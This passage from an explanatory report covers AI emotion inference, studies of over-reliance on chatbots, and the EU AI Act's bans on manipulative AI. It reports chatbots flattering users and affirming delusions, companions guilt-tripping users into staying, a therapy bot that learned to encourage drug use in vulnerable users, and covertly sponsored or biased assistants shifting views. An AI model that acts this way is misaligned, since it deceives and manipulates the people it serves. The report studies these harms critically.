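The detector works equally well in both places, but the app has so many users who are not in distress that the 5% it wrongly flags far outnumber the 90 users it correctly finds. If it wrongly flagged only 1% of them, 92% of the app's alarms would still be false.

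Whether this matters depends on what happens after an alarm. Showing 5,000 people a helpline number takes a moment of their attention, but sending the police to their homes or telling their employers would be indefensible.

An advertiser could profit from the same detector despite its errors. Of the 5,085 people it flags, 1.8% are in distress, compared with 0.1% of all users. If a lender wanted to sell high-interest loans to people in distress, an advertisement shown to someone in the flagged group would be 18 times as likely to reach one as an advertisement shown to a random user. The lender would lose only the money spent on advertisements to people flagged by mistake.

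### Products, patents and sales claims

Companies and schools have used emotion inference on customers, workers, job applicants and pupils. In 2019 the New York Times described software that monitored calls at the American insurer MetLife. It showed agents a coffee cup icon if they sounded tired and a heart icon if they did not sound empathetic enough, and supervisors could review the results. HireVue, which runs video job interviews, announced in 2021 that it had stopped analysing applicants' faces, though it continued to analyse their speech. In 2018 a school in the Chinese city of Hangzhou installed classroom cameras that classified pupils' expressions every 30 seconds. EU law now restricts such uses at work and in schools.

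Driver monitoring is common, but most systems detect tiredness or distraction, not emotion. Inferring tiredness from how long a driver's eyes stay closed is much more direct than inferring anger from a scowl.

In 2018, the New York Times began letting advertisers choose articles by the emotions a model predicted readers would feel. This requires no information about individual readers. Market researchers also record volunteers' faces as they watch advertisements. *Opportunities and Challenges for Using Automatic Human Affect Analysis in Consumer Research* warns that the link between facial expressions and feelings is moderate at best, though it suggests that spontaneous reactions to products may be more informative than reactions in abstract laboratory tasks.

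A patent shows that a company thought an idea was worth protecting, but not that the company uses it. In 2021 Spotify patented a way to recommend music based partly on the emotion in a user's voice. After campaigners objected, the company said it had never used the technology in its products and had no plans to.

Companies can also claim more than the science supports. In 2018 Microsoft stated on its website that its software could detect eight emotional states, and that people universally communicate these through particular facial expressions. Barrett and colleagues cited this as an example of the view they rejected in their review, and wrote that such products detect facial movements, not emotional expressions. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would withdraw the feature, citing a lack of scientific consensus about what emotions are.

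### The leaked Facebook document

In 2017, an Australian newspaper obtained a Facebook document about teenagers' feelings that was partly a sales pitch. The document described an analysis of 6.4 million young people at school, at university or in work, according to The Conversation's *Protecting young people's privacy as Facebook claims it can identify their anxieties*. The Drum (2017) reported that some were as young as 14.

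Facebook first apologised and then called the newspaper's article misleading, according to Silicon Republic's *Facebook denies it manipulates vulnerable teens for advertising*. In its statement, *Comments on Research and Ad Targeting*, the company said it offered no tools for targeting people by emotional state. It said an Australian researcher had done the analysis, using anonymous and aggregated data, to help marketers understand how people express themselves. Facebook also admitted that the research had not gone through its normal review.

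Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive, told a US Senate subcommittee under oath in April 2025 that Facebook identified when teenagers felt worthless or like a failure and shared this with advertisers. She makes the same claim in her book *Careless People* (2025). Her account contradicts the company's denial that it used such information for advertising.

The document does not show how accurate the analysis was. As with the film trailer, though, an average over many people can be accurate even when individual readings are not, and that can be enough to be useful to advertisers. The research found that young people tended to express "anticipatory" emotions early in the week and "reflective" ones at the weekend. A company selling diet products could time its advertisements to this pattern without knowing how any particular teenager felt.

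### Harm from wrong readings and from right ones

Misreading a person's emotions can lead to unfair treatment. If interview software mistakes an applicant's concentration for anger, the applicant may be rejected and never learn why. A more accurate system would make this less likely, but it would also have to be about equally accurate for everyone, or the errors would fall mainly on some groups.

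A correct reading creates a different danger because a company can use it to tell when someone's judgement is weakest. If the company then times an offer to that moment, the process harm comes from the reading being correct. Greater accuracy would make this danger worse, and making the system fairer would not remove it, so a rule that only required accuracy would not address it.

There is little public evidence on how well such targeting works. Facebook's 2012 experiment changed the emotional content of people's feeds, but not according to how each person felt. Matz and colleagues tailored advertisements to personality traits rather than moods. De Freitas and colleagues showed that emotional messages could delay people leaving a chat, but everyone received them at the same point, whatever their mood. These studies make it plausible that messages timed to a person's emotions would change behaviour,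 but none tested this.

A platform could fairly easily test whether advertising to people when they seem sad leads them to buy things they regret. It could pick out users who seemed sad, show a random half of them an advertisement immediately and the other half the same advertisement a week later, and compare how many in each group bought the product and how many returned it. If both sales and returns were higher in the first group, that would suggest it does. Companies may have run such tests privately.

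### Uses that can help people

Emotion inference can also help the person whose emotions are inferred. A warning to a drowsy driver may prevent a crash, and a false warning does little harm. In mental health care, El-Tawil and colleagues want models that predict how patients would rate their own feelings, because clinicians rely on those ratings to assess symptoms and decide when to intervene. Their results suggest that current models do not predict these ratings well enough, especially ratings of how calm or agitated a patient feels.

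Software may be more useful as a second opinion. *Silicon Minds versus Human Hearts* (2025) tested how well people and AI models could identify mental states from photographs of eyes. Pooled human answers were more accurate than pooled AI answers, and combining the two was more accurate still. The photographs show posed expressions, though, so the result may not apply to real patients.

Some treatment programmes teach autistic people to recognise emotions from standard facial expressions, and an app could do the same. But Barrett and colleagues report that this training does not transfer well to everyday life, where an angry person may be smiling. A mood diary that suggests a feeling and lets the user correct it avoids part of this problem, because the person who had the feeling chooses the final label.

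## Does relying on AI weaken people's own judgement?

A mood diary that lets users correct its guesses leaves the final judgement to them. People hand over more of their judgement in some other uses of AI. Suppose a woman uses a chatbot to write to her brother about their mother's care. If the chatbot drafts all her letters, she may get worse at writing them. If she asks it whether her brother is being selfish and simply accepts the answer, she has deferred to it on a question of value. If it keeps suggesting phrases that favour a care home, she may come to favour one herself without noticing its influence.

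Any of these three effects could happen without the others, though people often merge them into the single claim that AI is eroding the ability to think. The evidence for each also differs. Researchers have tested the effects on skills and opinions in randomised trials, while most of the evidence on deference comes from analysing conversations afterwards.

### Practising less

Cognitive offloading means reducing the mental effort of a task by using an external aid, such as a shopping list, a calculator or a search engine. People usually do better with the aid, but may do worse when they lose it. A calculator does only the arithmetic, whereas a chatbot can also work out which calculation to do.

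*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) tested this with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. In four sessions, pupils practised maths problems and then sat an exam on similar problems without help. Some classes practised with only textbooks and notes. Others had either a GPT-4 chatbot resembling ChatGPT or a tutor version that had teachers' solutions to work from and gave hints instead of answers. The table shows average exam scores out of 100, adjusted for differences between the groups.

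| | Practice | Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Standard chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Tutor version | 64.5 | 31.7 (not significantly different from textbooks) |

The standard chatbot cut exam scores by 17%, or 5.4 points. The tutor version avoided nearly all of this harm, but even pupils who more than doubled their practice scores with it did no better in the exam.

The researchers think pupils relied on the standard chatbot for answers instead of working through the problems themselves, since their most common message was "What is the answer?" The chatbot's mistakes do not seem to explain the harm. It solved the practice problems correctly only 51% of the time, but its errors of logic did not significantly worsen pupils' exam results, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. If relying on the chatbot caused the harm, today's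 more accurate chatbots could do just as much. Pupils who used the standard chatbot also did not realise they had learned less.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) found a similar effect in adults. In the study, 52 programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a software library none of them had used before. Half had a chatbot that could write all the code. This group did not finish significantly faster and averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards without AI, compared with 67% for the others, according to a summary by Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without the chatbot had typically run into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for those who had it, and fixing these errors was probably good practice.

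Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the chatbot. Those who relied on it to write or repair their code averaged 24% to 39%, depending on their exact approach. Those who asked it to explain the code, or asked only about concepts, averaged 65% to 86%. But only two to seven people used each approach, and they chose it themselves, so the more curious programmers may simply have asked better questions.

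### Giving up sooner

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people also stop trying. In three trials with 1,222 Americans, some participants worked through a series of problems with OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar, which would give answers on request. The researchers then removed GPT-5 without warning and set three more problems. A control group did all the problems without AI. The table shows how both groups did on the last three.

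| Trial | Solved, after using AI | Solved, control group | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second trial | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% (not significant) |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first trial probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants in the AI group could reach that threshold by copying answers. In the second trial, everyone took a short test without AI beforehand, and the gap was six points, compared with 17 in the first trial. Most of the harm was among the 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers. Those who had asked for hints did about as well as the control group.

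Liu and colleagues suggest that working alone feels slow and laborious after a run of instant answers. But participants received the same pay however many problems they solved or skipped, and some may just have been annoyed to lose the chatbot. A student facing an exam has more reason to persist.

Other recent results are mixed. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people who played a game with AI help finished with an average of 27 of 64 discs, compared with 22 for those without it. The AI group had no reliable advantage when they later played alone, and those who had done best with the AI tended to do worse without it. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) covers millions of answers on a commercial maths platform over nearly three years after ChatGPT's release, and reports that pupils spent less time on problems and learned less from them.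 This study is much larger and more realistic than the trials, but its estimate of AI's effect is indirect, based on comparisons between different kinds of problem and between supervised and unsupervised work.

Two other kinds of evidence, brain recordings and surveys, deserve less weight than they often get. *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, a small MIT study from 2025, used EEG to record people's brain activity while they wrote essays. It found lower activity in those using ChatGPT and warned that such use builds up "cognitive debt". But lower activity is unsurprising when a task is easier, and does not by itself show that any ability has declined. Surveys have linked frequent AI use to weaker critical thinking and less mental effort, but people who dislike hard thinking may use AI more, and the findings on effort relied on workers' own impressions.

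The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's study failed to learn something new but lost nothing they already knew, and the same is largely true of the Turkish pupils. Shen and Tamkin's study is therefore not proof that AI makes people slower and dumber, though Goedecke observes in *How does AI impact skill formation?* that readers are treating it that way. There is less evidence about established skills. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 study that raised the concern that doctors who perform colonoscopies become less skilled after working with AI, but it was observational.

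### Deferring on questions of value

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of how people defer to a chatbot. It covers 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, the chatbot website run by Anthropic, where two of the study's four authors work.

The study measures what it calls situational disempowerment, the extent to which people's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not true to their own values, or their actions do not fit those values. For example, if someone asks an AI assistant about a plan to clear a forest for development, the assistant could distort their view of reality by convincing them that the forest is only scrubland. It could distort their value judgement by pressing them to put economic needs first when they care more about nature. Or it could distort their action by drafting a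 public comment that misstates their position.

A transcript rarely reveals a person's values or what they did next, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, such as whether a user handed moral judgements or personal decisions over to Claude. They compare this to a doctor's power over a patient, which does harm only if the doctor acts against the patient's interests as the patient sees them.

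To protect users' privacy, Claude models rated the conversations. The most common severe problem was the potential to distort a user's view of reality, which they flagged in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 with this problem. Severe potential to distort users' values or actions was rarer, but each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000.

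Personal subjects carried much more risk than technical ones. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, as did about 5% of those on health or on society and culture. Less than 1% of conversations on software development did, though they made up about 40% of all use.

Users usually asked Claude for the kind of response it gave. Some said that relatives or intelligence services were persecuting them and offered evidence, and Claude agreed. Others asked whether they were in the wrong in a relationship, and Claude called their partner "toxic" or "narcissistic". Some had Claude write their romantic messages word for word, and it told them how many hours to wait before sending them.

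The researchers also looked for signs that distortion had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators as a result. In 0.018%, users had acted in ways that did not fit their values. Some of them had sent messages drafted by Claude and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found no signs of distorted value judgements. These figures probably miss many cases, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may not return to say so.

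### More common and better liked

Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment grew over that period, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It also grew within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards personal conversations can't fully explain the increase.

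The rise came at about the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it was too gradual for the releases alone to explain. Users may have started to trust Claude more or confide in it more. The people who leave ratings may also have changed. As chatbots make fewer simple mistakes, users have less reason to complain about code that doesn't run, so personal conversations would make up more of the ratings even if nobody's behaviour had changed.

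Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. They did so less often when they seemed to have acted against their own values, but still more often than average when they had adopted a false belief. This is a problem for companies that train chatbots on user approval, which already encourages flattery. Unlike people who regret sending a message, people who have come to believe in a conspiracy don't know that anything went wrong, so they have no reason to mark the conversation down.

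However, Anthropic's own training may not make the problem much worse. The researchers tested a preference model trained to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers, using 360 invented prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies from Claude. Selecting the answers this model scored highest did not much change how common such replies were.

The study can't establish what Claude caused, because the researchers saw each conversation in isolation and someone who describes a plot against them may have believed in it for years. Its rates are also uncertain, as they are for any rare event. More than 95% of the software's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels. If the software wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076%.

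### Suggestions that change opinions

Software can also influence people who never asked it for an opinion. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment in which researchers asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set to favour one side. The assistant affected both the opinions they expressed in their posts and those they gave in a survey afterwards.

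Williams-Ceci and colleagues extended this to more contentious subjects in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026). In two experiments, 2,582 people wrote about issues such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons, while an autocomplete tool offered suggestions that favoured one side. Their attitudes moved towards that side. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports that the change was about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5 and occurred even when people did not accept the suggested text.

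Half a point is an eighth of that scale, close to the 13 points out of 100 that chatbots achieved by openly arguing with British participants. The comparison is rough because the issues and participants were different. People know they are in an argument when a chatbot disagrees with them, but most of those who used the autocomplete tool thought its suggestions were reasonable and noticed neither the bias nor the change in their own views.

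Warnings that the AI might be biased made little difference. Unlike people shown the tags in the DISARM experiment, people given a general warning still have to find the bias themselves, which is hard when each suggestion is only a few plausible words.

Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* quotes Mor Naaman, who worked on both projects, calling this "the subtlest of manipulations". That fits Susser and colleagues' idea of hidden influence, at least when someone has biased the tool on purpose, as the researchers did. A commercial writing assistant could be similarly biased without anyone intending it.

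A writing assistant can also misrepresent people without changing their minds. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 2,939 people wrote paragraphs giving their political opinions, with and without help from one of three leading AI models. The AI's help distorted readers' impressions of the writers and their opinions. The woman writing to her brother could send a letter that sounds more certain about the care home than she is, and he would respond to a view she does not hold.

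### Tools, experts and reasonable deference

There is a good case that much of this reliance is harmless. Sharma and colleagues themselves point out that someone who uses GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars has lost a skill but no power over their life. Children rely on their parents and patients on their doctors. If cognitive autonomy meant working everything out alone, nobody would have it. A person who has good reason to trust an adviser, and can stop listening at any time, is still using their own judgement.

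This argument holds for skills unless people need the skill to check the tool or to learn something else. The programmers did worst at finding errors, a skill they would need to supervise an AI that writes code. Liu and colleagues argue that fractions matter because pupils need them for algebra. An adult who already understands fractions loses little by letting a chatbot do them. Checking will also matter less as AI becomes more reliable. But people can only make an informed choice to offload a task if they know what they lose by it, and the Turkish pupils did not.

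Deference to AI on questions of value is harder to assess. Sharma and colleagues hold that people have to discover their values for themselves, so even a well-meaning AI may disempower them by substituting its own. That seems too strict. A woman whose partner hits her may need someone to tell her plainly that this is abuse, yet under the study's criteria a chatbot that told her this and told her to leave could count as a risk to her judgement. People also ask friends and priests whether they have behaved badly, and often benefit from the answer.

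The better objection is that chatbots are not yet reliable advisers on personal disputes. They get only one side of the story and, as Cheng and colleagues found, too often agree with it. A friend who knows both people can correct for a one-sided story. The users who wrote "it wasn't me" had deferred to a chatbot in a way they themselves rejected, though the study found few such users.

The argument that relying on AI can be reasonable deference does not apply to the writing assistants. Unlike a patient who decides to trust a doctor, the people using autocomplete had not decided to take advice on the death penalty. They did not know the autocomplete was influencing them, so they could not judge whether it deserved their trust.

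### What would show a lasting loss

None of the main trials ran long enough to show a lasting decline in judgement. Liu and colleagues tested participants immediately after they had used AI for less than 15 minutes. They cite one trial, by Barcaui, in which undergraduates who had used AI for coursework still performed worse later. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference between the effects of shorter and longer periods of AI use. This gives no sign that harm builds up with longer use, but the analysis concerns how well students learn, and they could learn a course well while losing older skills.

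A convincing study would follow several thousand students or trainees for at least a year, but keeping a control group away from AI for that long would be hard. In two of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, which took about an hour, between a quarter and a third of the people told not to use AI used it anyway. A more practical study would give everyone an assistant and randomly vary whether it answers at once or first asks the user to try.

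The researchers would need to test people without AI at the start, during the year and some months after it ended. The tests should include skills participants already had, to distinguish losing a skill from failing to learn one. They should also include recommendations with deliberate mistakes, to see who notices, and personal decisions that participants could later review against the values they stated at the start. Before the final test, a random half of each group could practise for a few hours. If that closed the gap between users of the two kinds of assistant, people had only been out of practice. If not, the assistant that answered at once would have done more lasting damage.

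## Which manipulative AI does the EU AI Act ban?

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that distort people's decisions through manipulative or deceptive techniques, if this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. One such decision is enough, even if the person's judgement suffers no lasting damage. Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

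The main guide to both bans is the *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025), which the European Commission, the EU's executive, published two days after the bans took effect. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the Commission wrote them partly for the authorities that enforce the Act, so they are a good indication of how those authorities will read it.

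### Technique, distortion and harm

A company breaks Article 5(1)(a) only if all four of these conditions hold:

1. The company supplies or uses an AI system in the EU.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably weaken people's ability to make an informed decision and so lead them to a different one.
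4. The distorted behaviour causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Subliminal techniques influence people without their awareness, as when a video flashes an image too briefly for viewers to notice. Manipulative techniques usually exploit biases or psychological weaknesses, for example through messages tailored to someone's personal data. A technique can count as manipulative even if the person knows about the influence but cannot resist it. Because the ban does not require concealment, which Susser and colleagues made central to manipulation, it could cover a chatbot that openly pleads with a lonely user to stay.

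The European Commission says the ban can cover manipulation that nobody intended, although the word "purposefully" suggests otherwise. It says a system can be banned if it picked up manipulative techniques from its training data, or learned them because people rated them more highly. In its guidelines, the Commission supports this reading by citing Carroll and colleagues' work on manipulation without human intent. A company that took suitable precautions can still avoid the ban if the manipulation was incidental.

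Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information. A chatbot's ordinary factual errors generally don't count if the company has warned users, built in safeguards and kept the chatbot out of sensitive areas such as health and elections. A company would be harder to excuse if it knew an instruction made its chatbot less accurate but kept the instruction because it made the chatbot more persuasive.

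The guidelines draw on EU consumer law to interpret the third condition. An authority need not prove that a technique changed anyone's decision, only that it was likely to. Authorities normally consider an average member of the affected group, but can consider a particular person if the system tailors its messages to individuals. Distortion can include effects on how people form opinions. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, describes this criterion as highly subjective and potentially difficult to apply.

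Significant harm can be physical, psychological or financial. The European Commission tells authorities to consider how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable those people are and whether the harm builds up. Self-harm encouraged by an AI system would qualify, but a bruise usually would not.

The insurance chatbot plausibly meets the first three conditions. It remembers that a customer lost their job and warns that someone in that position cannot afford another financial blow, exploiting a personal weakness to sell a policy the customer might otherwise have refused. But the policy costs €80, which is unlikely to be significant harm, so the ban probably does not apply.

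### Age, disability and economic situation

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit a vulnerability arising from a person's age, disability, or specific social or economic situation. It does not require a manipulative technique or an appreciably weakened ability to make an informed decision. The European Commission explains that people in these groups may already be less able to make such decisions or protect themselves. The system must still materially distort behaviour, and significant harm must be at least reasonably likely.

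Its examples include a toy that rewards children for increasingly dangerous dares, and software that targets people in poor neighbourhoods with advertisements for predatory loans. Temporary unemployment and heavy debt can count as economic situations, so the insurance customer might qualify. Harm that is minor for most people can be significant for someone vulnerable, but €80 would probably still be too little. A loan the customer could not repay would be a much stronger case.

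Loneliness is not on the list. The Commission reasons that it is not a specific social or economic situation because anyone may experience it. Exploiting loneliness may still break Article 5(1)(a).

### Where lawful persuasion ends

According to the European Commission's guidelines, persuasion is lawful if it is open about the system's aim, gives people relevant and accurate information and leaves them free to decide. It may appeal to emotion as well as reason. Advertising is not manipulative in itself, even when AI personalises it. However, the guidelines treat it as manipulation when a company secretly infers consumers' emotions and offers them higher prices at the moment they are most likely to buy.

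The guidelines also say that manipulation often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense, while persuasion aligns both sides' interests. This is a poor test, because a shop assistant can describe an expensive insurance policy honestly and still earn a commission on a purchase that is bad for the customer, and someone can manipulate a friend for the friend's own good.

The Act bans a process harm only when a serious outcome harm accompanies it or is likely to follow. The guidelines give the benevolent example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. They conclude that it falls outside the ban because the discomfort is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. Susser and colleagues would still object to the subliminal techniques.

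### A feed, a companion and a shopping assistant

The table applies the bans to three systems. Its verdicts are judgements about how the guidelines would probably apply, because the Commission insists on assessing each case on its facts.

| System | Banned technique or listed vulnerability? | Material distortion? | Significant harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed ranked for engagement | Doubtful for adults, plausible for children | Uncertain | Unlikely for most adults, possible for children |
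| Companion that uses guilt to stop a user leaving | Probably | Doubtful for one goodbye, plausible if the user becomes dependent | Only if serious dependence or other harm is likely |
| Shopping assistant with a hidden sponsor | Probably | Probably | Unlikely for small purchases, possible for risky financial products |

The European Commission gives personalised recommendations as an example of lawful persuasion if the algorithm is transparent and users have control. An engagement-ranked feed may offer little transparency or control, but that alone does not make it manipulative. A recommender that learned to change users' tastes to keep them watching, as in Carroll and colleagues' simulation, would be a stronger case of manipulation, but an authority would still have to identify significant harm. Switching on X's algorithm shifted some political opinions by about five percentage points,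 yet a changed opinion about immigration is not in itself a physical, psychological or financial injury.

The argument is stronger for a feed that children use. The guidelines say that AI systems that use addictive reward schedules to keep young people dependent may cause serious harm, such as depression, eating disorders and lost sleep. They distinguish this practice from legitimate efforts to increase engagement that respect children's autonomy and safety, so an authority would need evidence about the particular feed's design. The guidelines cite a meta-analysis linking teenagers' social media use with depressive symptoms, but that link could arise partly because depressed teenagers use social media more.

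The guilt-tripping companion probably uses a manipulative technique, since its plea gives the user no good reason to stay. But in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, such a plea kept people only 26 seconds longer than a neutral farewell did. A delay that short does not count as significant harm, and may not count as material distortion.

The result could change over months of use. One of the European Commission's examples of potential significant harm is a companion that uses emotional cues to make people dependent, with possible consequences including suicidal behaviour. Its example of a lawful companion is one that is made to seem human and keeps users more engaged, but is not likely to cause unhealthy attachment or other serious harm. An app that pleads with users every time they say goodbye could resemble either example. Kirk and colleagues found that relationship-seeking chatbots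 made signs of dependency more common, but they tested the effects of warmth and did not test guilt. If the user is a child, the case would be easier to make under Article 5(1)(b), because the Commission's guidelines specifically mention chatbots that simulate emotions and foster unhealthy attachment.

The shopping assistant comes closest to meeting the first three conditions. In Salvi and colleagues' book experiment, a chatbot instructed to persuade got far more people to choose sponsored books than a search engine did. The Commission's definition of an informed decision includes understanding how the system may affect one's behaviour, and a customer who does not know about the sponsor lacks that understanding. An unwanted book costs little, but an assistant that secretly steered people's savings into a risky fund could meet all four conditions.

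### Is the ban too narrow?

Boine (2025) argues in *The AI Act Manipulation Gap* that the Act covers too little because it focuses on subliminal techniques and purposeful manipulation. Boine proposes defining manipulation as "using someone as a means against themselves". This definition requires no minimum level of harm, and it would cover an assistant that uses a customer's trust to sell them something they would be better off without.

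The guidelines address part of this criticism by including manipulation that a system learns without anyone intending it. But they don't bind the Court of Justice, which could read "purposefully" more literally. The ban would then not cover much of the manipulation that systems learn by maximising engagement or approval.

The harm threshold is a bigger limitation. Suppose a hidden sponsor costs each of ten million shoppers €5, or €50 million in total. The European Commission tells authorities to consider how many people a system affects, but it also says the effects on individuals must always be material and significant. If that is right, the ban doesn't cover the €5 losses, however many there are.

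The Commission argues for a narrow reading because violations of these bans interfere the most with other people's freedoms and carry the highest fines. A company that risks a fine of 7% of its turnover should be able to tell in advance what is illegal, and a ban on every appeal to emotion could catch ordinary advertising and fiction. Other laws can deal with less serious manipulation. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, for instance, does not require significant harm. A narrow ban is therefore defensible, but only if those other laws work.

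The ban can cover harm that builds up over many small interactions. Recital 29, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, expressly includes harms that "may be accumulated over time", as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* shows. The guidelines add that addiction-like behaviour can count before the harm has appeared, as long as that harm is reasonably likely. An authority could therefore assess a year of nightly conversations with an AI companion as a whole. It would have difficulty finding evidence, however, because the randomised trials of companions have lasted only weeks.

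The ban is harder to apply to harm to society. Article 5(1)(a) covers harm to groups, and under the guidelines, wider social damage can make individual harms more serious. But a feed might make millions of people slightly more hostile to their political opponents without seriously harming any of them. The Commission replies that other EU laws address this, including the restrictions on targeted political advertising and the DSA's requirement that very large platforms assess risks to society.

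Causation requires that the technique affect what a person does and that this behaviour lead to the harm. The European Commission asks only for a plausible connection, which authorities can support with scientific research and information about how the system affects people in practice. They need not wait for an injury. But companies are not responsible for outside events they could not reasonably foresee, such as a crisis in a user's private life. A company sued or investigated over a suicide could usually point to such an event.

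If a company had run its own randomised tests on an AI companion that pleaded when users left, those tests could provide the best evidence of causation. The guidelines say that a system's opacity may affect the conclusion, but they don't specify whether it should help the company or count against it. A company should not benefit from failing to test. The guidelines give this view some support, because they consider what the company could reasonably have foreseen as well as what it knew.

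The list of vulnerabilities leaves out many weaknesses that emotional profiling could find, including grief, infatuation and lack of sleep. Williams and colleagues' simulated therapy chatbot learned to encourage drug use and other harmful behaviour only in users who seemed gullible or dependent on it. Neither trait is on the list, though some of these users might qualify because of a disability. Under the guidelines, exploiting other weaknesses can still break Article 5(1)(a). That rule fits the therapy chatbot well, because encouraging someone to take drugs is likely to cause serious harm. It is harder to apply to a company that times an ordinary offer to a moment of sadness, since an authority must then prove both a banned technique and an appreciable effect on the person's ability to decide.

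### Telling people that they are talking to AI

The transparency duties in Article 50 of the Act apply even without proof of manipulation or harm. Providers must design systems that interact with people so that users know they are dealing with AI. Companies that use emotion recognition must tell the people exposed to it. Deepfakes and some AI-generated texts about matters of public interest must be labelled. These duties have applied since 2 August 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary by the law firm COBALT.

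Telling people they are dealing with an AI helps most when it could pass for a human, as when a scammer uses it to imitate a relative's voice. It does much less for someone who downloaded a companion app and already knows it is software. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, flattery affected people's judgement about equally whether they thought it came from a person or an AI. A shopper who reads "You are chatting with AI" also still doesn't know that a sponsor is paying for the answer. The European Commission accepts that people may remain deceived despite such notices, and says the ban can still apply if all its conditions are met.

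The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, deals with manipulation before a product reaches users. Developers of the most advanced models who sign its safety chapter agree to assess and reduce four risks: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of human control, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. On manipulation, the code mainly covers strategic efforts to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

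The code therefore covers some of the harm to society that Article 5 handles poorly, and developers do not have to wait for an identifiable victim. An assessment could include experiments such as Akbulut and colleagues'. However, developers set their own criteria for acceptable risk, and the code focuses on large-scale manipulation, so it is poorly suited to an AI companion that pleads with one user at a time.

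### Enforcement and the 2026 changes

Authorities have had little time to enforce the bans. The provisions on fines took effect on 2 August 2025, according to the law firm CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices*. But the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) said in May that the enforcement rules would apply only from 2 August 2026 and that countries were still designating authorities. AI Law Wiki's *News EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*, written before that date, reported no formal enforcement actions over prohibited practices.

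In the same review, the European Commission considered whether the list of bans needed to change. Most of the member states it consulted saw no need yet, largely because they had no practical experience of enforcement. The Commission thought the existing bans covered the most harmful dark patterns, addictive designs and self-help chatbots. It still decided to monitor these systems and AI companions, and to collect more evidence about them.

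The review found a gap concerning AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. These systems do not manipulate the victims into doing anything, so the Commission concluded that neither Article 5(1)(a) nor (b) covered them.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July, added bans on both kinds of system and left the manipulation bans unchanged. The new bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

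The amending law also gives the Commission more power to supervise AI systems directly. With some exceptions, the Commission now supervises systems made by the same company or corporate group as their underlying general-purpose model, and systems embedded in very large online platforms. It would therefore normally handle a case against a leading AI company's own chatbot or a major platform's feed, while a national authority would usually handle one against a small companion app built on another company's model.

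The new bans would be easier to enforce than the old ones. A supplier can break them if its system foreseeably and repeatedly produces the forbidden material and lacks reasonable safeguards, even if nobody shows that the material changed anyone's behaviour. Legislators could write a similar rule for companion apps that repeatedly use guilt when users try to leave. An authority could then test an app with simulated users, as De Freitas and colleagues did, without first proving that anyone became dependent. Defining the forbidden replies would be the hard part, since "I'll miss you" may be manipulative or just polite.

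## When does European law forbid inferring emotions?

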